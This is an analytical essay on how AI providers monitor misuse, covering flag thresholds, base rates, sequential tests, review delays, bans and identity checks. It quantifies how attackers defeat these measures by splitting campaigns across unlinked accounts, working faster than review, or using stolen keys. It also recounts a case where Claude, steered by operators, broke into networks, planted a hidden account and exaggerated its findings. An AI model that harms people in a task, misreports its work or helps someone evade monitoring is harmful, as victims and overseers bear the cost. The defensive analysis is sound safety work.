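Under a strike rule, the provider bans an account only after a set number of flags. Suppose 100,000 users each send 100 requests, and one of them is running a misuse campaign. The monitor flags 5% of that user's requests and 0.1% of everyone else's. We assume for now that flags are independent and bans are immediate. If the monitor flags each request with probability p, the chance that a user gets fewer than k flags in n requests is the sum of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n−i) for i from 0 to k − 1, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i requests out of n.

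| Ban at | Chance that the misuser survives | Harmless users banned | Misusers among banned users |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | 0.6% | 9,521 | 1 in 9,600 |
| Second flag | 3.7% | 464 | 1 in 480 |
| Third flag | 11.8% | 15 | 1 in 18 |
| Fourth flag | 25.8% | 0.4 | 2 in 3 |

Banning users at the third flag instead of the first spares more than 99.8% of the harmless users whom a first-flag rule would ban, but it makes the misuser twenty times as likely to finish. To bring the misuser's chance of finishing back down to 0.6% under the three-flag rule, the monitor would have to flag about 8.7% of misuse requests instead of 5%.

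Strike rules are much worse against short campaigns. A misuser who needs only ten answers has a 60% chance of avoiding a first flag and a 99% chance of avoiding a third.

Heavy users are a problem for strike rules as well. If flags never expire, 8% of harmless users who send 1,000 requests will collect three. The provider could wipe the count every month, but that would also erase the evidence against a slow campaign. A misuser who sends ten requests a month for ten months has an 89% chance of never getting three flags in the same month, but only an 11.8% chance of getting fewer than three in total. A provider worried about biological weapons, where projects take months, therefore has reason to keep flags for a long time.

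### Base rates

In this example, 17 of the 18 people banned at the third flag are innocent, even though the misuser is almost 5,900 times as likely as a harmless user to collect three flags. There are so many more harmless users that the few who collect three flags by accident still outnumber the one misuser likely to be caught. Overlooking this difference in numbers is called the base-rate fallacy.

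Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both the sick and the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The general formula, which is Bayes' theorem, is

share of banned users who are misusers = πt / (πt + (1 − π)u)

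where π is the base rate (the share of users who are misusers), t is the chance that a misuser gets banned and u is the chance that a harmless user does.

Axelsson applied this to a small computer network that logs a million events a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even if the monitor detects every intrusive event, it must raise false alarms on no more than about one harmless event in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false alarm rate, lowering the detection rate to 70% only reduces the share of real alarms to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system more than the detection rate does.

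The same is true of the first-flag rule. If the monitor flagged 10% of misuse requests instead of 5%, about 1 in 9,500 banned users would be a misuser, barely better than 1 in 9,600. If it flagged a tenth as many harmless requests, the figure would be 1 in 1,000. Detection still matters a great deal for survival, but a provider with too many false alarms can't act on the detections it has.

The base rate of one in 100,000 is an assumption, and the results are sensitive to it. If one user in 10,000 were a misuser, more than a third of those banned at the third flag would be misusers. If one in a million were, the share would be about 1 in 170. Providers publish little that would narrow down the base rate. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but this figure excludes misusers the company didn't catch. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught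 Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company's September 2026 report gives no broader figures on the scale of the misuse it detects.

### What a reviewer adds

A human reviewer can read the conversation behind a flag, which provides new evidence. Suppose a reviewer looks once at each account that reaches a given number of flags, and correctly identifies 90% of misusers but mistakes 1% of harmless users for misusers.

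| Review at | Accounts to review | Misusers among banned users | Chance that the misuser survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | 9,522 | 1 in 107 | 10.5% |
| Second flag | 465 | 1 in 6 | 13.3% |
| Third flag | 16 | 5 in 6 | 20.6% |

Reviewing accounts at the second flag gives the misuser about the same chance of avoiding a ban as banning automatically at the third, and it bans about five harmless users instead of 15. Reviewing at the first flag would catch slightly more misusers, but at ten minutes per account it would take nearly 1,600 hours, compared with 77 at the second flag.

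Keeping reviewers attentive would also be hard. Axelsson believed that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. A reviewer who has cleared thousands of accounts in a row might not recognise the misuser with the assumed 90% reliability.

Review matters most for harmless users whose work looks like misuse. Suppose one harmless user in a thousand does such work, perhaps studying viruses, and the monitor flags 5% of their requests. A three-strike rule would ban about a hundred harmless users for every misuser. Requiring more strikes wouldn't help, because the monitor flags these users at the same rate as the misuser. One remedy is to check such users in advance. Anthropic exempts some customers from its real-time classifiers after examining their organisation's legitimacy and security practices.

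Reading the conversation may not reveal the user's intent either. Anthropic writes that nobody can reliably identify intent in highly technical areas of biology where the same work can serve good or bad ends. In May 2026, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to alter the chikungunya virus, which can cause months of severe pain. The company investigated further partly because the work was planned at a military research institute, though the application presented it as civilian.

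### Adding up the evidence

A strike rule ignores how many of a user's requests were not flagged. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out the sequential probability ratio test, which takes those requests into account. Here, the test compares the hypothesis that the user is a misuser with the hypothesis that the user is harmless. After each request, the provider divides the probability of what it observed under the first hypothesis by the probability under the second, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total.

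In the example, a flag adds ln(0.05/0.001), or 3.91, to the total. A request without a flag adds ln(0.95/0.999), or −0.05, so it takes about 78 of them to cancel one flag. In Wald's test, the provider decides that the user is a misuser if the total reaches an upper limit and that the user is harmless if it falls to a lower one. If α is the acceptable chance of banning a harmless user and β the acceptable chance of clearing a misuser, the limits are approximately

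upper limit = ln((1 − β)/α), lower limit = ln(β/(1 − α))

Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. A provider that uses the test can therefore catch misusers after fewer requests.

A provider can't clear someone for good, because a harmless user may start a campaign later. Suppose it therefore keeps only the upper limit. If one user in 100,000 is a misuser, a sensible limit is ln(100,000), or 11.5, where a user is about as likely as not to be a misuser. Three flags in the first seven requests would reach this limit, as would four in the first 86, but four spread over several hundred requests would not.

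A harmless user's chance of ever reaching this limit is at most 1 in 100,000, however many requests they send. A four-strike rule with no expiry bans 1.9% of harmless users who send 1,000 requests. But 34% of campaigns of 100 requests survive under this limit, compared with 26% under the four-strike rule. Wald's method has little advantage when every user sends the same number of requests, because the number of flags already contains nearly all the evidence.

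Wald's method is more useful when the monitor gives scores instead of a yes or no. A request for a recognised weapons recipe might be 500 times as likely to come from a misuser, and an oddly worded chemistry question only twice as likely. A strike rule has to count each request as one flag or none, whereas Wald's method weights each by how much more likely it is to come from a misuser.

One drawback is that a long harmless history offsets later flags. A user with 1,000 unflagged requests has a total of about −50, and it would take more than a dozen flags to return it to zero. The usual remedy, CUSUM, never lets the total fall below zero. A harmless user who keeps sending requests will then eventually reach the limit, but this takes at least 100,000 requests on average.

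### When the assumed rates are wrong

Wald's test assumes that the provider knows how often the monitor flags each kind of user. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of a skilled misuser's requests. That is ten times the harmless rate, but the total still falls by about 0.01 per request on average, so the misuser looks more innocent as the campaign goes on. In this example, the same happens to anyone with a flag rate below about 1.3%. A harmless specialist whom the monitor flags on 5% of requests is exactly as likely to be banned as a misuser with the same flag rate.

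The test also assumes that requests are independent. If a harmless user rewords a wrongly flagged question twice and gets two more flags, the test multiplies the odds of misuse by 50 three times, or by 125,000 in all. If the second and third flags were certain to follow the first, they add no evidence, and the odds should rise only by a factor of 50.

Providers can estimate the rates from conversations they have already labelled. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tests one such method, which learns the distribution of a monitor's scores at each step of a conversation and uses it in a sequential test. The paper compares this method with a single threshold on the raw score, using the same labelled data for both. The false alarm rate in these experiments is the share of whole harmless conversations that a monitor flags, so it includes the accumulated risk of a false alarm across steps.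 But providers can't use labelled examples to estimate how often a monitor would flag a misuser whose methods they have never seen.

### When the ban comes late

Until now every ban has been immediate. Let L be the review delay, measured in attempts, and suppose the actor keeps getting answers until the ban takes effect. A flag on any of the last L attempts then comes too late to matter, so the actor only has to get through the first N − L attempts without one:

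S = (1 − d)^(N−L)

If the review delay L is as large as N, every campaign succeeds. With 100 answers needed and a 5% chance of detection per attempt, survival is 0.6% with no delay, 7.7% with a delay of 50 attempts and 60% with a delay of 90.

A provider experiences the delay in days, so L depends on how fast the actor works. Suppose a review takes two days.

| Attempts per day | Attempts during the review (L) | Survival, 100 answers at d = 5% |
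|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.8% |
| 25 | 50 | 7.7% |
| 45 | 90 | 60% |
| 50 or more | 100 or more | 100% |

A two-day review queue is fast enough to interrupt someone who asks three questions a day between laboratory experiments, but software can send all 100 requests in a few minutes, before anyone reviews a flag.

Delay also makes strike rules much weaker. If the third flag triggers a ban, a delay of 50 attempts before the ban takes effect raises the misuser's chance of survival from 11.8% to 54%.

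Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that monitors must identify cyberattacks by AI agents in real time, since otherwise the attack succeeds. They measure how many turns an attacker takes before the monitor flags a harmful turn, and count the full length of the attack if the monitor never flags one. This measure reflects the damage better than the share of attacks the monitor eventually catches.

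### Pausing and blocking

In their plan for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest pausing users who have many requests waiting for human review. A pause stops the actor as quickly as an automatic ban, but the provider can reverse it and apologise. Suppose the provider in the 100,000-user example pauses accounts at the second flag and the reviewers always recognise the misuser. The survival probability is then 3.7%, compared with 28% if the account stays open for another 50 attempts. About 464 harmless users would lose access until someone reads their conversations. The provider could reduce this disruption by, for instance, pausing only questions about biology.

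A mistaken block harms the user much less than a mistaken ban, so the provider can block requests in real time on weaker evidence than it would need for a ban. Greenblatt and Shlegeris give the example of refusing the most suspicious 2% of requests, or passing them to a weaker model, while people read only the top 0.2%.

Without bans, blocking protects a service only to the extent that the monitor catches misuse. If a monitor blocks 5% of misuse requests, a user needs about 105 requests to get 100 answers. The same monitor can stop nearly every campaign of that length if each flag leads quickly to a ban. A monitor that blocks nearly all misuse requests can protect a service even if its reviewers are slow.

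A real-time monitor has to work fast enough not to delay the conversation much. In tests by Alfano and colleagues, the server held back each piece of an answer until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared hardware with a model serving 64 users, the typical wait for the first words rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The probe made most of its detections of recorded attacks before the answer began. However, three language models that judged the coding sessions as a whole raised fewer false alarms, flagging between zero and three of the 3,217 harmless sessions, while the probe flagged 18. The comparison is loose because the methods used different thresholds and procedures, but it suggests why a provider might block with a fast monitor and use a slower one to decide on bans.

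False alarms also limit blocking. The classifiers Anthropic deployed in 2025 were smaller than those in its public demo and had a lower false positive target. Anthropic warns that they may therefore be easier to defeat than the demo results suggest.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case that shows how much attackers can do before they are banned. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Over the next ten days, the company investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate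 and worked with the authorities. It disclosed the case that November.

By the time of the bans, the group had broken into a handful of its targets. Claude had collected passwords, moved through internal networks, and extracted and sorted data. In one database theft, it also created a hidden account for later use. Anthropic found evidence that the group passed ongoing access to other teams once the initial intrusions had met their goals.

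Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and its shorter summary puts human involvement at perhaps four to six critical decisions per intrusion. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the operators passed the work off as defensive testing. According to the full report, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. This fits the survival formula, but the attempts came so fast that a lot of harm could happen before detection.

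In the report's examples, Claude took one to four hours to get from scanning a target to a foothold inside it, and two to six hours to extract a database. Even at the slowest of these speeds, the group could complete two break-ins, one after the other, if an account stayed open for one more day. It was also attacking several targets at once.

It is harder to say how much the bans prevented. They ended the group's use of the accounts Anthropic had found, and most of the roughly 30 targets had no confirmed breach. But some of those attacks may have failed anyway, since Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. A ban can't recover stolen data or remove a hidden account from a victim's network, so the notifications may have helped the breached organisations more than the bans did. Anthropic doesn't say when the operation began or how many requests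 it involved, so d can't be estimated from this case.

The company's response included work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier and on investigating operations spread across many accounts. Brown and colleagues use the case to argue for monitors that combine evidence from several accounts.

### Delays in the 2026 cases

Blocking and banning had quite different effects in some cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report. In one, involving a chikungunya grant application, the classifier blocked every related exchange it saw while Anthropic investigated. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, the same month as the first block, but the operator regained access within days.

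The company also discovered in May that a researcher had been using Claude for several weeks, over thousands of messages, to plan work on adapting bird flu to mammals. If each message had carried even a 0.1% chance of an immediate ban, only about 5% of users would have reached 3,000 messages. Real-time blocking limited the damage by keeping the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, whose help the company judged to be mainly clerical. In another case, a user took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research with a much stronger model, Opus 5. The classifiers allowed this because the research aimed to weaken the virus. A ban the next morning would have come after the document was finished. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm.

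Some criminals in the report worked even faster relative to the bans. One group spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an AI key stolen from a victim, and breaches by the same network of criminals took as little as a few hours. A lone political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Stolen keys also complicate the decision to ban, because the flags appear on the account of a customer who has done nothing wrong. A reviewer who recognises the misuse still has to work out whether the account's owner is responsible.

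## What a ban costs the attacker

The survival formula treats a ban as the end of a campaign, but banned users can regain access. The operator behind the chikungunya grant application was back on Claude within days. OpenAI banned the suspect in the Canadian mass shooting of February 2026 from ChatGPT eight months before the attack. It has a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but according to a letter its vice president of global policy sent to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026), it discovered the suspect's second account only after the suspect's name became public. The letter doesn't say when that account was opened, so it may have existed before the ban. In the letter, OpenAI promises to improve its detection of repeat violators.

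A ban can end the campaign, or it can remove only the account, in which case the attacker opens another and carries on with the answers already collected.

### How many accounts a campaign uses up

If the actor can always open another account, the campaign eventually succeeds, and what matters is how many accounts it uses up. Attempts that fail unnoticed again drop out, and each of the others yields either a useful answer, with probability a/(a + d), or a ban, with probability d/(a + d). The number of bans before the Nth useful answer then follows a negative binomial distribution, which describes how many failures come before a fixed number of successes. The chance of exactly k bans is

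C(N + k − 1, k) × (a/(a + d))^N × (d/(a + d))^k

and the mean number of bans is N × d/a. If a campaign needs 100 answers, d is 5% and no attempt is wasted, the mean is 100 × 0.05/0.95, or 5.3 bans.

An actor with a limited supply of spare accounts succeeds if the bans don't outnumber the spares.

| Spare accounts | Chance of collecting 100 answers at d = 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 11% |
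| 3 | 24% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 8 | 91% |
| 11 | 99% |

The monitors and reviewers perform equally well in every row, but an attacker who can't replace a banned account will almost certainly fail, while one who can buy a dozen faces only a modest expense. A d of 4.5% is enough to hold an actor with no spare accounts to a 1% chance of success, but the provider would have to raise d to about 12% to do the same for an actor with five.

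Better detection also hinders attackers much less when they can replace a banned account and continue. Doubling the detection probability d from 5% to 10% cuts the chance of survival more than 200-fold if the first ban ends the campaign. If the attacker can continue, it only raises the average number of bans from 5.3 to 11.1, which roughly doubles the number of accounts to replace. Refusals also lead to more bans because the attacker has to make more attempts. If only one attempt in ten is useful and d is 5%, the average campaign uses up 50 accounts, so five spares would be almost no help.

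Many bans fall somewhere between these extremes, because some actors get back in and others don't. Let v be the chance that an actor returns after a ban. Only the remaining share of bans, 1 − v, ends the campaign, so

S = (a / (a + (1 − v)d))^N

In the same example, survival is 7.4% if half of banned actors return, 59% if nine in ten do, and 95% if 99 in 100 do. A provider that measures d carefully but doesn't know v therefore knows very little about S.

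These figures hold only if d is the same on every new account. d might be higher if the provider recognises the actor from what they ask, or lower if the actor has learned from the last ban.

A criminal whose harm accumulates across answers can keep operating at a profit as long as each replacement account costs less than it earns. If d is 5%, an account gets an average of 19 answers before it is banned. At $10 per answer, it earns $190, so a replacement must cost less than that.

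### Counting lost accounts

Before ChatGPT existed, security researchers were already counting lost accounts to measure the burden on an attacker. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) studies online services that label images. An attacker wants to make the service mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that a person would barely notice. Finding the right alteration usually takes thousands of queries with very similar pictures.

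Chen and colleagues designed a defence that stores each account's queries. When a new picture arrives, a neural network converts it into a short list of numbers, and the system measures its average distance from the 50 most similar pictures the account has sent before. If that distance is below a threshold, the service cancels the account. They set the threshold so that the system would flag about 0.1% of ordinary pictures. They assumed that attackers could open as many accounts as they wished, but that each would require something, such as a fee or a valid credit card or phone number. They therefore judged the defence by how many accounts an attacker would lose for each success.

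In tests on small colour images, two existing attacks always succeeded. One needed about 325,000 queries on average and would have lost 6,377 accounts, while the other needed about 14,700 and would have lost 288. Both would have lost an account roughly every 51 queries, close to the fastest rate possible, because this defence needs 50 earlier images for comparison. Chen and colleagues designed other attacks to evade the defence. The most effective of these succeeded 76% of the time and would have lost 97 accounts.

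We could describe the same results as a 100% success rate or as a nearly perfect defence, depending on how easily attackers could replace banned accounts. None of these attacks would have had a realistic chance if each ban had been final, but if accounts were free, the defence would only have inconvenienced the attackers.

Chen and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would need to avoid all 97 detections and keep a single account. Depending on how the service stored past queries, the attack would take more than a year or require about $1,500 in fees, compared with about $20 without the defence. The service could also deliberately delay cancelling accounts slightly, so that attackers learn less about which query triggered the detection. One such schedule would allow at most 10% more queries per account, which would reduce the number of accounts lost from 97 to about 88.

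Feng, Fawaz and colleagues later cut the number of accounts to two or three in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023). Their attacks had an easier goal, since any wrong label counted as success, whereas the attack that lost 97 accounts had to produce a chosen label. Even so, a count of lost accounts reflects only the best attack tried so far, and attackers may lose only three accounts per success when a provider believes they lose 97.

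### Converting bans into time

Clymer and colleagues measure a ban's effect on the attacker in lost time. Their paper sets out a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Its hypothetical developer is concerned with novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer argues that safeguards make misuse so slow that few novices will persist long enough to succeed.

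Red-teamers who keep getting banned during a test spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results become more erratic. The developer instead lets them continue, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds a penalty to the time they have spent. This penalty worsens their score, so they still have a reason to avoid bans.

A separate red team estimates the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks meant to stop a banned user from opening a new account. Experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team can't try. The developer needs to do this only once for each set of checks, and existing studies may already provide the answer.

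The developer estimates E(r), the total time a novice would spend evading safeguards to get r requests fulfilled, including time lost to bans. The estimate combines and extends the testers' curves of requests fulfilled against time spent. E(r) is a random variable because some people are luckier or more skilled than others.

To turn this into risk, experts estimate how a novice's chance of success would grow with the time invested if the assistant had no safeguards. Call this curve p_pre. A novice who makes Q requests a day would need r/Q days for r requests. With safeguards, the novice reaches the same chance of success E(r) later, which is the paper's equation 4:

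p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A novice who gets three answers a day needs about 33 days to collect 100. If bans and the search for jailbreaks add ten days, the novice has the same chance of success on day 43 as they would have had on day 33 without the delay.

The experts also estimate the distribution of how long novices are willing to persist. The developer averages p_post over that distribution to get the chance that a campaign succeeds, and uses that chance to estimate yearly damage. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist with no assistant to get the harm the assistant adds.

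Equation 2, which gives that baseline, contains an error. It uses p_pre, the curve for an assistant without safeguards, instead of the curve for no assistant, which the paper defines separately. As printed, the equation implies that a safeguarded assistant never adds risk, because safeguards can only slow a novice down.

In a simplified version of the model, bans that only delay an attacker can end the campaign if the delays are long enough. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers to succeed and collects three a day, and novices give up at a constant rate, after 60 days on average. If d is 5% and only bans cause delays, the novice's chance of finishing depends on how long each ban delays them.

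| Time lost per ban | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| 2 days | 48% |
| 7 days | 32% |
| 30 days | 7.4% |
| Permanent | 0.34% |

A ban that takes two days to get around barely matters to an attacker prepared to spend two months. A ban that takes a month to get around stops most attackers, but more than twenty times as many still finish as under a permanent ban.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model and acknowledge that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative:

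- Novices need at least two weeks to succeed.
- The number of attempts a year is fixed, and attempts are spread evenly over the year.
- Attempts are independent.
- The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
- Novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

The fourth assumption is the important one for bans. It is reasonable when a banned person can always get a new account with some effort, and that effort delays the project. This describes a lone novice who has to stop work to get through an identity check, but not someone who opened spare accounts in advance or someone who replaces an account while waiting for cells to grow. Equation 4 adds the delay to the working time as if the two never overlapped, so it would overstate the value of a ban in the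 last two cases.

The conversion understates the effect bans can have in other cases. An arrest may end the project and remove the person running it, which no number of days can represent. A provider could enter a very large penalty for permanent exclusion, but a team that spends a few weeks trying to open new accounts can't show that the remaining barrier would hold for ten years. Fear of prosecution might also keep some people from starting, whereas the model holds the number of attempts fixed. The hypothetical developer reports serious cases to the authorities, but its penalty covers only the time needed to return. Leaving out arrests makes its risk estimate too high, which is the safer direction for an error, though it also gives the developer no credit for what may be the strongest part of its enforcement.

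### Identity checks

A fee that discouraged a determined novice would be too high for everyone else. At a d of 5%, a campaign for 100 answers uses 6.3 accounts on average, including the first. A $100 joining fee would add about $630 to the campaign's cost, but would cost 100,000 harmless customers $10 million in total. The fee would have to be about $4,800 per account to use up a $30,000 budget. Providers need a check that honest customers can pass cheaply once and that a banned person can't easily pass again. Requiring a passport comes close.

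Greenblatt and Shlegeris want the identity checks in their Redwood Research plan partly so that few people can hold more than one account and partly so that the authorities can prosecute attackers. Prosecution matters because each member of a group can verify an account. A group of six would have five spare accounts and a 57% chance of collecting 100 answers at a d of 5%. If each ban also led to an investigation that stopped the whole group half the time, that chance would fall to 7%. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would also consider banning close associates of a banned user, at least temporarily, and taking links to banned people into account in later identity checks. That could get all six accounts banned at once, but it would also punish some people just for knowing a banned user.

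They doubt that a provider could require identity documents for its main service, where they expect cybercriminals to operate, and they acknowledge that bans there might not work without that requirement. Providers have since begun to ask for documents in some cases. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires an original government-issued photo ID and sometimes a selfie, and one person can verify only one account or organisation. Businesses may have to supply registration documents, which OpenAI may check against official records. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also requires a physical ID and possibly a live selfie, for certain capabilities and as part of routine checks. It mentions no limit on how many accounts one person can verify.

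These checks make a ban final only for services that require them. A customer who fails OpenAI's verification keeps whatever access they already had, so someone banned from a verified account may still be able to use a less capable model through an unverified one. Someone using a stolen API key also benefits from its owner's good standing.

Identity checks inconvenience honest users and reduce their privacy. When Anthropic introduced its checks, some users worried about how the company would store and use their documents, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Persona, an outside company, holds the IDs and selfies. Anthropic can consult them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but promises not to train models on them. OpenAI doesn't accept digital or temporary paper driving licences, and its staff can't override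 a failed result or explain it in detail. A person without an accepted ID may therefore lose access to a feature without having done anything suspicious.

### Restricted tiers and resellers

Restricted access tiers go further by making customers apply. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a pilot, begun with GPT-5.3-Codex, to give defenders stronger cybersecurity tools based on identity and trust. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, applicants may have to describe their defensive work and organisation, and approval isn't automatic. To rejoin, a banned member would need a new identity with a credible professional history, which takes far more effort to get than a new email address.

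The tiers vary in how many people they let in. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unlocking more powerful capabilities at higher levels of verification, while Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. The US government became involved in June. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request, and Anthropic released its strongest cybersecurity model on a limited basis with the administration's approval. For Astra, OpenAI planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first and to more defenders later. Google also keeps its most cyber-capable configurations in a separate tier, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

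A provider with only 40 carefully chosen customers has little reason to worry about banned users returning under new names. But a hospital or small software company outside the 40 can't use the model to find its own security weaknesses, even though attackers may eventually have a similar model. Giving more customers access helps more defenders, but keeping banned users out then depends more on the quality of the provider's checks on new customers.

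Resellers can undo all this if they pass on access without checking who their customers are. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that from 20 November 2026, services that give others direct access to OpenAI's models need the company's approval. Using a model in an app's own features doesn't by itself require approval. The rule closes this way around a ban only if OpenAI examines how resellers identify their customers, and the review also burdens small resellers with honest customers.

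### Bans at more than one provider

Even if one company checks identities perfectly, a user it bans can move to a competitor. Suppose three equally capable services each allow one account per person and don't share their bans. A lone actor then has two spare accounts and an 11% chance of collecting 100 answers when d is 5%. If the services shared their bans, the chance would fall to 0.6%. But a harmless researcher banned by one company in error would then lose access to all three, and the companies would have to exchange personal information about people whom no court has found guilty of anything.

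When an attacker can easily replace a banned account, a provider may do better to restrict the account than to close it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes Astra's stricter refusals for higher-risk users. These refusals lower the chance of a useful answer without forcing the attacker to open a new account, which would have no record of suspicion. The advantage lasts until the attacker notices that other accounts get better answers.

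The harder it is for banned users to return on another account, the longer a provider can wait for better evidence before banning. In the example of 100,000 users, banning at the first flag removes thousands of harmless users, yet a misuser with five spare accounts still has about a 57% chance of finishing. If bans were final, the provider could wait for a third flag and a human review, and the misuser's chance would be only 20.6%. The review matters more when bans are final, because a harmless user banned by mistake can't get another account.

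## Linking attempts made through different accounts

An actor with ten accounts can use them all from the first day, instead of keeping nine in reserve for when the provider bans one. Each account then sends a tenth of the requests and collects about a tenth of the flags. Whether the provider notices the campaign depends on linkage, its ability to tell that requests from different accounts come from the same actor. Survival therefore has to be calculated for the actor, because calculating it for each account would make one campaign look like ten nearly harmless customers.

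In the earlier three-strike example, the monitor flags 5% of a misuser's requests and 0.1% of everyone else's, and the provider bans an account at its third flag. Here d is the chance that a request is flagged, because one flag doesn't lead to a ban. A misuser who sends 100 requests from one account has an 11.8% chance of avoiding a ban. If the misuser instead sends ten requests from each of ten accounts, each account has a 98.85% chance of staying below three flags, and the chance that all ten do is 0.9885^10, or 89%.

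The monitor flags about five of the 100 requests in both cases, but the cases differ in how many of those flags the provider counts together.

| Accounts the provider can link | Chance that it bans none of them |
|---|---|
| None | 89% |
| 5 of the 10 | 51% |
| 8 of the 10 | 23% |
| All 10 | 11.8% |

Suppose one user in 100,000 is a misuser. Five flags in 100 requests from one person would make misuse about 26 times as likely as innocence. If that person splits the requests evenly across ten accounts that are not linked, an account with one flag in its ten requests still has odds of about 3,100 to 1 of being harmless, and typically six of the ten accounts would have no flag at all. Linking the accounts also makes a ban more effective, because otherwise the actor loses one account and continues with the other nine.

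Linking accounts that belong to different people can also do a lot of damage. Suppose a provider treats everyone behind one office's network address as a single user, and 100 harmless employees each send 100 requests. Together they will get about ten false flags, and a three-strike rule would ban the whole office 99.7% of the time. A test that also weighs unflagged requests, as Wald's does, would clear the office, including any misuser who worked there.

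### What providers have managed to link

The best public evidence that accounts can be linked comes from an investigation of companies that used Claude's answers to train their own models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic connected the activity through network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. The accounts traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.

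Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, and many of the prompts would have looked ordinary on their own. The pattern became clear when variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. But linking accounts didn't always identify the campaign's requests. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and also carried requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one of a network's accounts, another replaced it.

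A later case involved far more traffic from fewer accounts. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

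These cases are weak evidence that a provider could link the accounts in a weapons project. Volume and repetition helped expose the distillation campaigns, but 100 varied questions from ten accounts would show little of either. The operator of a large network also has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each account after the first has a 1% chance of sharing a traceable detail, such as a payment card, with the rest. Ten accounts would all stay separate 91% of the time, but 3,500 accounts almost never would. If better identity checks raised the chance to 10% per account, ten accounts would all stay separate 39% of the time.

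### Grouping requests by what they ask for

A provider that can't tell who owns an account can still compare the requests made through different accounts. This approach grew out of work on monitoring single users. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that well-guarded models usually refuse to answer. Brown and colleagues simulated users who pursued such questions through requests that each looked harmless. Their defence kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's history and used a language model to review them together.

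The paper measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Reading the requests together raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger of two models and from 0.76 to 0.79 for the smaller. Detection became less precise when harmful requests made up a smaller share of a user's history. The defence assumed that the provider could trace every request to one user. The paper acknowledges that an actor might use several accounts, but argues that this takes effort and that switching between accounts could look unusual.

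In their 2026 work on distributed attacks, Brown and colleagues dropped the assumption of a single account. Their monitor compares requests from all users:

1. An ordinary monitor reads each request with its conversation and scores how suspicious it looks.
2. Another model converts the text into a list of numbers, giving texts with similar meanings similar numbers. The system adds the request to the group with the closest average, or starts a new group.
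3. Each group keeps a record of its most suspicious requests, without duplicates.
4. If the request looks suspicious, or its group has collected enough evidence from different sessions, a second language model reads the evidence together and decides whether to refuse the request.

Comparing each request with the group averages takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The second model processes only a small share of cases, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

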